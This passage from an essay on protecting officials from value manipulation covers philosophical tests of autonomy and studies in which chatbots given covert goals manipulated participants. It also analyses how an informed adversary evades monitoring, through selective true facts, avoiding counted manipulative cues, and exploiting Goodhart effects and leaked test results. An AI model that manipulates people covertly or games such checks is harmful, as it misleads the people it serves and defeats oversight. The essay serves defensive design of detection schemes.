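and converting him is worthwhile from the third showing onwards. If only the final Bob's opinion counts, it is worthwhile from the first. If only the original Bob's opinion counts, the system should leave him alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, that last rule would have it keep him one, and bring him back if he recovered.

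Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules of this kind and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Five of them correspond to ways of judging the official's change:

| Whose opinion of the change counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Hers, after the change | Anyone who wins her over has permission |
| Hers at each moment along the way | A long enough campaign outweighs her early objections |
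| Hers when she took office | It locks in whatever she valued then |
| Hers as it would have become without the AI system | It rules out help in improving her values, and nobody can observe that version of her |
| That of every self she could become | It often permits no influence at all |

Carroll and colleagues warn that reflective endorsement allows even more influence than judging a person moment by moment, because the person's objections before the change don't count at all.

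Giving the earlier self all the authority can also harm the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but who would hate it if he became one. A system that served only his original ambition would push him to write poetry and keep him at it, however miserable he was.

The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. They call an AI system's plan of action $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if every self would score it at least as highly as the system doing nothing:

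$$EU_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the total score that the self in state $\theta$ would expect to give. A campaign that moved the official from 70 to 45 would pass only if she would approve of it both at 70 and at 45. The adversary would then need her consent before the change too, which is far harder to get than her consent afterwards.

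But the rule is very strict, because it counts selves who may never exist. If the official could become a fanatic who despises all dissenters, that possible fanatic can veto the prisoner's memoir. Carroll and colleagues accept that doing nothing will often be the only option. An inquiry could consult only the selves she has actually been. That would remove the fanatic's veto, but it would also remove the protection for anyone she might become.

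They also argue that the scores alone may not be enough to determine whether an influence was legitimate. If Bob were a child and the material were reading lessons, he might hate them at first and be grateful later. The scores could be exactly the same, but most people would think the lessons were right. Someone who knows only who approved and when can't tell the two cases apart. The model also can't directly represent preferences about how a change comes about, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation. The official's written statement would supply those preferences.

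### Changes she can't judge in advance

Asking beforehand works only if the person can understand what she is being asked. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't understand some of the most important changes in advance. Having a child teaches people what it is like to be a parent, which they couldn't have learned any other way, and may also change what they care about most. They can't work out beforehand how much they will value it, and afterwards they judge it by standards that the experience helped to form.

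Paul also imagines a chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has become one says that it is wonderful and that no human can understand it, but all of this testimony comes from people whom the change has affected. An official who hears from five colleagues that a retreat transformed their thinking is in much the same position, and an adversary might have run the retreat.

Experiences that involve no manipulation can have the same effect on an official. Suppose she wrote at the start that she would never want to care less about freedom of assembly, and then spent six months governing a city during deadly riots. She may say that she had no idea what she was writing about, and she may be right. Ashton and Franklin give chronic illness as another experience that can change even a person's meta-preferences.

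*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that anchoring people to their current values may prevent experiences of this kind. It points to Pettigrew's proposal that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of what her past, present and future selves value. If the official's earlier 70 and present 45 had equal weight, she would decide as if her answer were 57.5. But an adversary who wanted decisions at 45 could still get them by moving her present answer to 20. Averaging therefore makes his task harder but not impossible, and Pettigrew proposed it as a way for people to make their own choices rather than as a defence against manipulators.

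A better reply is that people can often judge the means of a change even when they can't judge its result. People can't know beforehand how parenthood will change their values, but they can still decide freely whether to become parents. Paul herself suggests that people may choose such an experience to find out who they will become. Likewise, the official could agree to spend a month listening to riot victims and to accept whatever change followed.

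An adversary may still know more than she does. If he has watched two hundred officials go through the same month, he can predict fairly well how their answers will change, although each of them thinks the outcome is unknown. Before she agrees, somebody should tell her what happened to the others, including those who regretted it.

### Whether an endorsed change can be corruption

Suppose the inquiry discovers the whole campaign, and the official learns who selected her papers, what he wanted and what he left out. She reads the missing material, spends a month away from his influence and comes back still at 45. She says she is grateful to him. A sceptic will ask in what sense her values are corrupted. Parents and teachers also shape people's values on purpose, without asking first, and we don't usually call the results corrupt. Frankfurt would probably side with the sceptic, since he held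 that the origin of a person's desires doesn't matter as long as she identifies with them.

Very few inquiries would meet the sceptic's condition. The choice-blindness experiments can't show how many participants would have gone back to their original opinions after learning of the trick, because the researchers revealed it only after the last ratings. It would also be hard to tell whether the official was fully informed. If the adversary has changed which sources she trusts, she may read everything he left out and dismiss it.

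But suppose she really is informed. Anyone who agrees with the sceptic then has to clear her, and would have to even if a drug had produced the change, provided she approved with full knowledge. A rival campaign might also have moved her to 95 and left her just as grateful. If so, her approval is no evidence that she has learned anything, because she would have approved either way. The sceptic can reply that he never claimed the change was an improvement, only that the values are now hers. That reply seems right to me, but it no longer treats endorsement as resembling learning, which is what made it attractive as a test.

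Someone who calls her corrupted could give several reasons, but each raises a problem. If the reason is that her earlier self would have been appalled, then a person who gave up a prejudice she once cherished was corrupted too. If the reason is that 45 is the wrong weight for dissenters, the critic needs a theory of correct values and has no grounds to object to an adversary who manipulates people towards the right ones. If the reason is how she was changed, then two officials could hold the same values for the same reasons while only one of them was corrupted.

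The inquiry may not have to choose between these answers, because it can ask a narrower question about her office. She uses her power on behalf of other people, so an outsider who has selected her values has gained a say in government that nobody gave him, however content she is. Her government can therefore review her authority without claiming that her values aren't really her own. To be consistent, it should also be willing to review an official who has moved from 70 to 20 through her own reading, since her values have also changed since it appointed her. A private citizen who has no authority over others and harms nobody doesn't have to justify such a change, and in her case the sceptic is much harder to answer.

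## Examining how the change came about

Suppose two officials who once answered 70 now answer 45, and both give the same reasons and stand by them. One spent the year visiting courts and talking to riot victims, while the other read papers that an adversary had picked to bring her to 45. We can't distinguish them with a questionnaire or by asking whether they endorse the change. The inquiry therefore needs a process test, which checks how a person's values changed rather than what they are now.

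### Two people with the same values

Philosophers disagree about whether it matters how a person acquired a value. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, restates his long-held view that it does. In his best-known example, Ann is an academic who works constantly and loves it. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has psychologists identify the values that make Ann so industrious and has neuroscientists secretly implant them in Beth. Afterwards the two women care about the same things equally strongly. Most people still feel that Ann's values are her own in a way that Beth's aren't.

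Frankfurt would disagree, since he thought only the person's present state mattered. Mele challenges this view with harsher cases, such as a woman who worked hard to become kind and then receives a ruthless killer's values overnight. He argues that a person isn't responsible for an act if four conditions hold: her long-standing values ruled out even wanting to do it; she was responsible for having those values; recent manipulation, without her consent, transformed them suddenly and radically; and none of her old values is left to hold her back.

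The slow campaign against the official doesn't meet these conditions, because it takes a year and much of her old concern for dissenters survives it. She may still not be responsible, since Mele's conditions describe one way to lose responsibility and don't rule out others. But a scheme that copied them into its rules would not cover gradual manipulation.

Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, denies that history matters in this way for blame. He discusses another of Mele's cases, in which manipulators turn Beth into a psychological copy of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then hurts someone out of malice, the malice is real, and Talbert thinks the victim can reasonably resent it wherever it came from. An inquiry can accept this, because its main task is to decide whether the official should keep her authority. People could blame the official for refusing, out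 of contempt, to allow a march and still want to know who had taught her the contempt.

### Telling her how it happened

John Christman, another philosopher, proposed a test that depends on the person's own judgment. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, describes two versions. In the first, from 1991, a value is a person's own if she approved, or would have approved, of how it developed, and her approval didn't come from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. In the second, from 2007, she must be able to reflect on the value at length, knowing its history, without feeling alienated from it.

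Both versions require more than present endorsement, because her verdict has to take the history into account. Suppose the official learns that an aide paid by a rival chose her court judgments. She may find that 45 no longer seems like her own view, much as a diner may lose interest in a restaurant after learning that the friend who praised it owns a share. That would be good evidence that she wouldn't have accepted this influence openly.

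If she shrugs, we learn much less. Weimer objects that her answer comes from her mind as it is now. The new Beth prizes hard work above almost everything, so she may well thank the dean. A manipulator can also make the new values so central that the target judges everything else by them. An adversary who expects the official to hear the whole story could prepare her months earlier by suggesting that everybody gets their opinions from somewhere and that only the reasons matter. This is a respectable opinion, and some of the philosophers above hold something like it.

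The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the usual fix, which is to require that the reflection itself be free of distortion or have an acceptable history. But checking this means examining how she came to reflect as she does, which restarts the regress from the discussion of endorsement. In practice, someone else has to judge the history, using standards that the designers, and ideally the official herself, wrote down before the adversary arrived.

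Mele's own account of when a value belongs to a person doesn't depend on what the person thinks of its history. As Weimer explains it, a value isn't hers if it arose in a way that bypassed her control over her mind and she is now practically unable to give it up. Weimer thinks this misses people who lose control of a value later. He discusses Alice, an addiction specialist who carefully decides to become addicted to heroin for research, then judges that she should stop and can't. He also argues that for a value to be a person's own, she must be able to recognise evidence against it as well as act on that evidence. Martin Luther said he could do no other than stand by his beliefs, and they may still have been his own. But we would start to doubt that they were if someone had shown him that the Bible passages behind them were forged and he couldn't take this in.

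An inquiry could similarly give the official a careful report on how peaceful most marches are and see whether she engages with it. This may reveal a conviction that no longer responds to evidence. But it won't detect an adversary who persuaded her with arguments and left her reasoning intact, and it may unfairly count against an honest official who is merely stubborn.

### Causes that nobody chose

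The official's original 70 also had causes she didn't choose, perhaps a good history teacher or a grandmother who had been a dissenter. If an unchosen cause disqualifies a value, she has no values left for the check to protect.

One reply is that a child has few settled values to override. The dean replaced values that Beth already held and had helped to form, whereas her parents were helping her become someone who could form values. This explains why we treat upbringing differently, although it doesn't excuse every upbringing. An adult whose employer slowly shapes her outlook is somewhere between these two cases.

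A more practical reply draws on Mele's distinction between positive and negative requirements. A positive requirement is that a person have a certain kind of history, such as having shaped her own character, while a negative one is only that she not have a certain kind of history. Mele accepts only the negative version, partly because of an imaginary woman, Athena, who comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values and a robust ability to discard any of them. If such a being is possible, he thinks, she could be responsible for the first thing she does.

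Investigators rarely meet anyone like Athena, but the negative version suits their work. They have to find a specific fault in how the value changed, such as a forged report, and the official doesn't have to show where each of her values came from, which nobody could do. But an adversary who leaves no trace will go undetected.

### Changes a person can steer

Recent writing on AI alignment asks which changes of value are legitimate. Ammann (2023) opens a series of posts with *1. Premise one*, which argues that human values are malleable. She then compares people who come to love jazz. One man suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts until he enjoys it. A woman joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. There is nothing wrong with loving jazz, so whatever troubles us about the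 woman's case must lie in how she came to love it.

Ammann's provisional answer is that the legitimacy of a change depends on how far the person determined it herself and whether she could slow, stop or redirect it. In a third, less clear case, someone with no particular interest in jazz becomes obsessed with it after a recommendation system keeps showing them jazz videos. Nobody forced them to watch, but they didn't set out to change, and the company that built the system probably wanted their attention. Ammann treats this change as partly legitimate, which seems right. An official whose AI system chooses her reading is much closer to this person than to the woman in the cult.

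One reader replied that a person may sensibly commit to a change she can't safely stop halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge. Ammann conceded that her standard would rule out some changes people would be glad of. She accepted that loss because she thought abandoning legitimacy risked much worse.

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract making the same case, holds that AI systems should avoid preventing legitimate value changes as well as causing illegitimate ones. A check can itself prevent legitimate changes. Ammann shares the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's worry that people who put a number on what they value stop noticing whatever the number leaves out. An official who reports a score for dissenters every month may come to think about the score instead of the dissenters.

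Ammann's standard is useful to an inquiry mainly because it leads to questions with factual answers. Did the official ask for this material, or did it arrive unrequested? Did she ever try to change the subject, and what happened when she did? If she asked for fewer reports on riots and kept receiving the same number, she can't explain that away by saying she now agrees with them.

### What to write down

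Nobody can answer such questions from memory two years later. The scheme has to record at the time who advised the official, what they showed her, and what they had but didn't show her. Each of these records helps with a different kind of fault, and an informed adversary can adapt to each.

| What the inquiry looks for | What could reveal it | What the adversary can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Copies of what she saw, for comparison with the facts | Use only true statements |
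| Pressure | Who contacted her, how often, and any threats or deadlines | Stay friendly and take longer |
| Exploited weakness | The timing of material against illness, grief or overwork | Spread it out so that no week stands out |
| One-sided selection | A list of what the adviser had available and didn't pass on | Influence the sources before they reach the adviser |

The records will have gaps because some influences on the official, such as friends, novels and dinner conversations, go unrecorded. Closing these gaps would mean monitoring her private life, which few decent people would accept as a condition of holding office. A more modest scheme would cover only official papers and conversations with AI systems, where logging is easy and a single adviser can have a great deal of influence.

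The records are also dangerous. An adversary who had both the record of what she read each month and her monthly answers would learn which arguments move her. Different people should keep the reading records and the answers, and combine them only after an inquiry has begun.

### Why a count of tactics isn't enough

Two recent experiments suggest that the number of manipulative tactics in the logs, such as false urgency, flattery or appeals to fear, would be a poor guide to how far anyone's views had moved. This would limit the value of using software to count such tactics and opening an inquiry when the count is high.

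The larger one, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), covers nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. They also faced decisions with real consequences, including one about money. Some talked to an AI model that had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues. Others talked to a model that had the same goal but not those instructions, and the researchers had told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. A control group read information cards.

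The researchers counted manipulative cues separately from changes in belief and behaviour. The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but the frequency of the cues didn't consistently predict its success. Results also differed between topics and between countries, so a threshold based on health conversations in one country may not work for political conversations in another.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested detection methods. In their study, called PUPPET, 1,035 participants asked a chatbot for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Depending on the condition, the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, a benevolent hidden aim or none. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved up or down by about 16 points on average.

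Shen and colleagues then applied four earlier methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, which together produced nine scores for each conversation. Eight of the nine had almost no correlation with the size of the change. The exception, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.14. The same method also scored whether the chatbot had used any unethical strategy, but that score did not help indicate the size of the change.

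Asking language models to predict the change worked better. Four models were given the conversation, the statement and the participant's first rating, and their predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual change. Adding the participant's personality and background made little difference for most of the models.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because the older methods only had to match the size of a change and didn't see the first rating, while the models also predicted the direction and knew where each person had started. Knowing the starting point helps a lot. Someone who starts at 95 can hardly go up, and regression to the mean will tend to bring her rating down whatever the chatbot says. A prediction from the first rating alone would be a better baseline for the models.

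Even taken at face value, the predictions are weak evidence about one person. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the average change for everyone would give a typical error of about 22. The best model's typical error was 20. The model might still help an inquiry decide which conversations to read first. Suppose staff can read a tenth of the logs and want the tenth that moved people most. If the figures followed bell curves, staff would find 10% of those conversations by picking at random, about 15% by using the persuasiveness rating, and about 30% by using the best model's predictions.

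Adding up a model's predictions over a year would also add up its errors. One model overestimated the change by an average of 2.8 points per conversation. With one conversation a month, its total would be 34 points too high after a year, and an official whom nobody had manipulated would appear to have been manipulated. The best model underestimated the change by 1.3 points per conversation. If an adversary moved the official by 2 points a month, or 24 points over the year, that error would hide about 15 of them.

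None of this proves that manipulative tactics don't work. Software that labels the tactics badly would obscure a real link between them and their effects, and a chatbot may press hardest on the people who resist most, which would also obscure the link. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harm even when it fails, because it is an attempt to bypass the person's ability to reason. For the same reason, an inquiry should establish whether an aide forged a report, even if the official didn't believe it.

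Taking a low count as reassurance would be a mistake. An adversary who knows that software is counting threats and flattery can leave them out, and these results suggest that he may lose little by doing so. The count would then drop to zero while the official's answers continued to decline.

### Persuasion by true facts

The official's adversary can even mislead her without saying anything false. In selective disclosure, an adviser picks true facts that will push someone in the direction he wants and lets her believe that he picked them fairly. Suppose the official is deciding how to treat a protest movement. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the movement is dangerous, meaning that four in ten of its marches turn violent, and a 90% chance that only one in ten do. Her adviser has accurate reports on all 100 of last year's marches, ten of which were violent. He sends her five reports, three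 on violent marches and two on peaceful ones.

If she takes the five as a fair sample, she should multiply her starting odds by how much better the first possibility explains them:

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.4^3 \times 0.6^2}{0.1^3 \times 0.9^2} \approx 3.2.$$

Odds of 3.2 to 1 are a probability of about 76%. Five true reports have taken her from thinking the movement is probably harmless to thinking it is probably dangerous. Seeing all 100 reports would have made her practically certain that it was harmless.

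Her arithmetic is correct, and her only false belief is about how the adviser chose the reports. If she had known that he set out to find three violent marches and two peaceful ones, she would have realized that he could almost certainly find them whichever possibility was true. The five reports would then have given her almost no evidence, and she should have stayed at about 10%. Knowing how he chose the reports would therefore have protected her in a way that checking every statement for accuracy wouldn't.

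So far only her beliefs about the movement have changed, but her values may change too. After a year of such reports, she may come to feel that people who march deserve less consideration, and that feeling can outlast the figures that produced it.

Facts seem to be a large part of what makes AI systems persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues report that in large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), the main influence on persuasiveness was how rich in facts a model's replies were. Tailoring the message to the person had only a small effect, and model size wasn't a main influence either. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that AI systems persuaded voters in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Other researchers have found larger effects from tailoring, perhaps because they defined it differently.

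This is partly good news, since people ought to change their minds when they hear relevant facts. But it is a problem for the designers, because a message dense with evidence looks the same whether or not the sender chose the evidence honestly. These findings also don't measure the effect of selecting evidence, and the DeepMind experiments can't isolate it because the control group's cards were one-sided too. An experiment could measure it by giving two groups the same number of true facts, chosen fairly for one group and slanted for the other, but none described here does.

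### When a record of omissions helps

If the scheme has kept the adviser's full file as well as the five reports he sent, an inquiry can show what he left out. In the example, he withheld 95 reports, 88 of which described peaceful marches.

Few adversaries would be so crude. Suppose the official receives 60 reports a year from a large file in which one in ten describes a violent march. A fair draw would include about six of these. Chance would be a very poor explanation for 18 but a plausible one for nine, since a fair draw produces nine or more about 14% of the time. Small steps can therefore go unnoticed in the selection of papers, as they can in her answers. But if the same adviser serves 20 officials and slants all their papers this much, together they will receive about 180 reports of violent marches instead of about 120, a difference that chance almost never produces. Inquiries should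 compare the files of everyone who shares an adviser, even if only one of them has been flagged.

A good adviser doesn't choose reports at random, though. Violent marches call for more decisions than peaceful ones, so an honest adviser may send many reports about them. It is fairer to compare the adviser's selection with what an independent adviser would have chosen. The inquiry should give two or three people the same file and the same question, without showing them the original selection, and ask each what the official needed to see. Honest advisers will also differ, and using several people lets the inquiry find out how much they normally disagree.

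The inquiry can then show the official what the others would have added. If her answer rises back towards 70, the omissions had probably lowered it. If it stays at 45, the inquiry has learned little, because she may have good reasons for her answer or may no longer trust the sources.

All this works only if someone other than the adviser logged the file before he chose from it. Otherwise he can delete what he doesn't want found. The log must also show what the decision-maker opened, because an adviser who knows that the inquiry will look for omissions can avoid omitting anything by putting every inconvenient report on page 300 of an annex. And someone on the inquiry must understand the subject well enough to see which missing paper would have mattered.

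The hardest adversary to expose this way influences what evidence exists and leaves the file alone. He pays for ten careful studies of protest violence and none of peaceful protest, or makes sure reporters hear about every broken window. The official's adviser then chooses fairly from what exists, the independent adviser chooses much the same papers, and their agreement seems to show that nothing is wrong. Investigators can detect this only by asking who paid for the material and what nobody studied.

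## Keeping tests secret, random and varied

An adversary who knows how an inquiry will examine the official's papers can prepare them to pass, just as he can keep her monthly changes small or supply reasons that she will endorse. Designers can make this harder by hiding part of the test, running it at times he can't predict, or using several tests that work differently. How much this helps depends on what goes wrong when somebody optimises against a measure.

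### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In each, a regulator cares about a goal $G$ but can only select on a metric $M$. For the designers, $G$ is having officials whose values nobody has manipulated, and $M$ is how closely each official's answers match her record.

In regressional Goodhart, the metric $M$ is the goal plus noise, so selecting extreme values of $M$ also selects extreme noise. Suppose that officials' values change over a year with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that measurement noise adds another 5. If an official's answer has fallen by 20 points, her values have on average fallen by only 10. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no choice of metric avoids this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on AI systems that are part of the world they reason about,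 calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right correction. These views are compatible, since the designers can halve the measured fall but still can't tell an official whose values fell by 7 points from one whose values fell by 13.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes cases into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in a storm stronger than it was built for. The designers learn what normal answers look like from officials nobody has manipulated. Among those officials, anyone who cares less about dissenters may well care less about press freedom too, so the designers might use one answer to check the other. That check could fail on a manipulated official, who might defend every newspaper and still regard dissenters as criminals, a combination the designers have hardly ever seen.

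In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking, after which their scores on two tests are less closely related. A scheme that reminded officials of last month's answers before each questionnaire, to make them more careful, could have a similar effect, because their answers would become steadier even if their values did not.

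Adversarial Goodhart involves somebody whose goals differ from the regulator's, and it takes two main forms. In one, which Manheim and Garrabrant link to Campbell's law, the adversary chooses his action knowing which metric the regulator will use. If he can make the official harsher in twenty ways, he will pick one that doesn't change her answers to the check. The other is the cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. If officials lose their authority when they fail the check, even an honest one has a reason to look up last year's answers and repeat them, which hides the change without any coaching from the adversary.

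*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category, and that it refers to who is acting while "regressional" and "extremal" refer to statistics. The objection seems fair, since Manheim and Garrabrant themselves describe an adversary as working through the other three mechanisms. All four therefore apply to a check on values, and the adversary decides which of the other three the designers will face. A check that has worked well on honest officials may do much worse against an adversary.

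The damage also depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a metric too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on the tail of the gap between metric and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. For example, if a government promotes the ten officials out of a thousand who give the steadiest answers, and someone has coached ten of the thousand to answer perfectly, those ten will fill the list.

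### What each result teaches the adversary

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a test should not rely on a secret method, but it can rely on a secret that is easy to change, such as which questions come up this month. Suppose the designers write 200 questions and draw ten at random for each month's questionnaire. After two years, one official will have seen about 142 of them. If twenty officials get separate draws and the adversary can read all their questionnaires, he will have seen about 95% of the pool within three months.

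The random draw is still useful after the whole pool has leaked, because he can't prepare her for only ten questions. If he neglects 20 of the 200, the chance that none of them comes up is about 34% in a given month but only about 0.2% over six months. Most of the protection comes from the number of subjects he has to cover, which doesn't depend on secrecy.

Revealing test results is a more serious leak, and machine learning has much the same problem. Researchers usually set aside part of their data, called a holdout set, to test a model on cases it hasn't learned from. If they keep adjusting the model after seeing its score, they gradually fit it to the quirks of that set.

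Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that a reused holdout set can overstate a classifier's accuracy. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half the time. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets but only about 50% on fresh data. The analyst had followed a common procedure and hadn't tried to cheat.

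An adversary can try several approaches on junior officials and keep the ones that lead to no inquiry. Those approaches will be suited to getting past the questions in use, so a pass becomes weaker evidence that an official's values are unchanged.

Dwork and colleagues also give a bound that shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that a secret set of questions, drawn at random, has a probability of at most $\beta$ of missing any plan that the adversary fixes in advance. If he then sees $k$ pass-or-fail results from the same set, he can have received at most $2^k$ different sequences of results, and he could have a different plan ready for each. The probability that his plan gets past the questions is therefore at most

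$$2^k \beta.$$

If $\beta$ is one in a thousand, five leaked pass-or-fail results raise the bound to 3.2%, and after ten the bound guarantees nothing. A single leaked score from 0 to 100, in whole points, can carry almost as much information as seven pass-or-fail results.

A run of passes reveals little because everyone expected it. If the designers replace the questions after the first flag, two years of monthly results from one official can take only 25 forms, either no flag or a first flag in one of the 24 months. The bound is then $25\beta$, or 2.5% when $\beta$ is 0.1%, whereas 24 unrestricted results could take nearly 17 million forms. The bound is useful only if the questions rarely miss a plan. If they miss one in five, it guarantees nothing after three unrestricted results.

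### Making a test last longer

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm for ordinary data analysis, called Thresholdout, that controls an analyst's access to the holdout set. When the analyst submits a measurement, the algorithm computes it on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two results agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the holdout result was close to it. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with noise added and deducts one from a budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

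When they repeated the pure-noise experiment with this algorithm, the false 63% disappeared. In another experiment, 20 of the attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. So limiting the feedback can prevent false results while still letting an analyst find real relationships.

A scheme for officials could borrow several of these features. Those running it could announce only that an inquiry had opened, without revealing the score or the question that triggered it, and retire questions after a fixed number of flags. Withholding these details fairly would be difficult, because an official who may lose her authority should be able to see the evidence against her. Colleagues will also notice if she is suspended. Designers should therefore assume that every inquiry reveals the questions behind it, and have replacements ready.

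There is also a theoretical limit on how long any such method can work. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, consider a program that holds $n$ hidden data points and answers an analyst's numerical questions about the population they came from. The analyst may choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. They prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient program can stay accurate for more than roughly $n^3$ such questions. Their analyst works in rounds of about $n^2$ questions, recovering one hidden data point in each round until almost all of them are known. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about $n^2$ questions, and efficient methods can stay accurate for nearly that many.

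These limits matter little when each official answers only twelve questionnaires a year. With 100 hidden questions, $n^2$ is 10,000, and twenty officials would take about 40 years to produce that many results. The theorems ignore constant factors, so 40 years is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the adversary would do much better to steal the file. He also doesn't need to recover every question, only to find one change that none of them detects.

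For designers, the more useful finding is that much depends on whether the questions adapt to earlier answers. Hardt and Ullman point out that if the analyst fixes all the questions beforehand, the program can answer exponentially many of them accurately. Similarly, if the scheme holds back its routine results until the end of the year, the adversary has to plan all twelve months without learning from any of them. Flags have to be acted on sooner, because a manipulated official would keep making decisions in the meantime. But the adversary can then infer from the absence of an inquiry that the official passed, so holding back results works best for pilot studies and for scores that wouldn't trigger an inquiry anyway.

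### Examining people at random

A thorough examination of the official's decisions and reading takes too long to repeat every month. Suppose the scheme examines her in one month out of ten, chosen at random, and that an examination detects the manipulation half the time. The adversary then has a 5% chance of discovery each month, and the chance that somebody catches him within two years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.5)^{24} \approx 71\%.$$

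But an informed adversary knows what the examiners look for. If he shapes the change so that an examination catches it only 5% of the time, the figure falls to about 11%.

| Months with an examination | Examination catches half | Examination catches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 71% | 11% |
| One in five | 92% | 21% |
| Every month | almost 100% | 71% |

Random timing therefore helps only if the test itself works. To make up for the weaker test, the examiners would have to test her ten times as often. Even that would not help if an examination also wrongly flags 5% of honest officials. An honest official would then have the same 11% chance of being flagged within two years, so a flag would be no evidence of manipulation.

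The calculation also assumes that each examination has an independent chance of success. Suppose instead that the examiners always recognise half of the methods an adversary might use and never recognise the others. The first examination still catches a randomly chosen method half the time, but the two-year figure falls from 71% to 46%, and more examinations cannot raise it above 50%. An informed adversary would choose a method the examiners never recognise.

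Random timing is most useful when the manipulation leaves lasting traces. If the examiners came every tenth month on a published timetable, an adversary who needed the official for a single decision could influence her just after a visit and let the effect fade before the next. With random months, he would face a 5% chance of discovery. Whether that deters him depends on how much exposure would hurt him. Examiners can improve on this by also reading the logs from the months they skipped. They should choose the months with dice, or something equally hard to tamper with, rather than let the AI system that keeps her calendar choose.

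### Using several tests

Suppose the scheme has three tests, and each misses 20% of manipulated officials. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same official only

$$0.2^3 = 0.8\%$$

of the time. If the same change gets past all of them, the figure is 20%, and the second and third tests add nothing.

Even a modest shared weakness removes most of the benefit of combining tests. Suppose one manipulated official in ten has changed in a way that none of the three tests can detect, and that the tests' other errors are independent. Each test still misses 20% overall, but all three together miss about 10%. A fourth test of the same kind would hardly help, and the money would be better spent finding out what the first three have in common.

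False alarms reduce the benefit further. If each test wrongly flags 5% of honest officials, and any flag leads to an inquiry, three independent tests will together flag about 14% of them. To bring that back to 5%, the designers have to make each test less sensitive. If test errors follow a bell curve, each test would then miss about 34% of manipulated officials, and the three together would miss about 4% rather than 0.8%.

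Whether the tests fail independently also depends on which changes they face, and the adversary chooses those. Suppose there are three tests and 1,000 possible campaigns. If each test misses a different 200 campaigns, and the overlaps are what chance would produce, eight campaigns get past all three. An adversary who picks a campaign at random has a 0.8% chance of picking one of those eight, but one who can work out what the tests miss will use one of them. He can't control the random noise in a test's results, though, so even a campaign that he knows usually gets past the questionnaire may be caught on a given occasion.

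Tests are less likely to all fail together if they rely on different evidence. A questionnaire records what the official says, a review of decisions records what she does, and a process test examines what information reached her. If one AI system summarises the material for all three, they share a weakness that none of them would reveal.

### Whether intuition and reasoning can check each other

Intuition and explicit reasoning already give people something like two tests of this kind. In the comments under his post, Dai guessed that this safeguard would stop most human manipulators but not a much stronger optimiser. He cited Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where human manipulators had already got past it.

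The researcher Dai was answering cited the success of explicit reasoning in unfamiliar conditions, while agreeing on balance that persuasive wrong arguments probably exist. But nobody designed aeroplanes or central banks to defeat human reasoning, so success with them shows little about how people would fare against someone searching for arguments that defeat it. Dai also suggested that reasoning might eventually reach the right answer given enough time and friendly people to talk to, but perhaps only for the few who are especially good at it. A busy official may have little time and few friendly people to talk to.

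Dai asked whether anyone had tried the same idea in machine learning, by having very different systems check each other. The researcher recalled that combining neural networks of different designs mostly didn't help, because an image that fools one tends to fool the others. Some simpler methods, which compare a new image with stored examples, seemed more robust, but the researcher didn't know whether anyone had combined the two kinds. This was an uncited recollection from conversations in 2018, so it deserves only modest weight. Machine-learning detectors are also vulnerable to deliberate attack, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* says even superintelligent systems might be.

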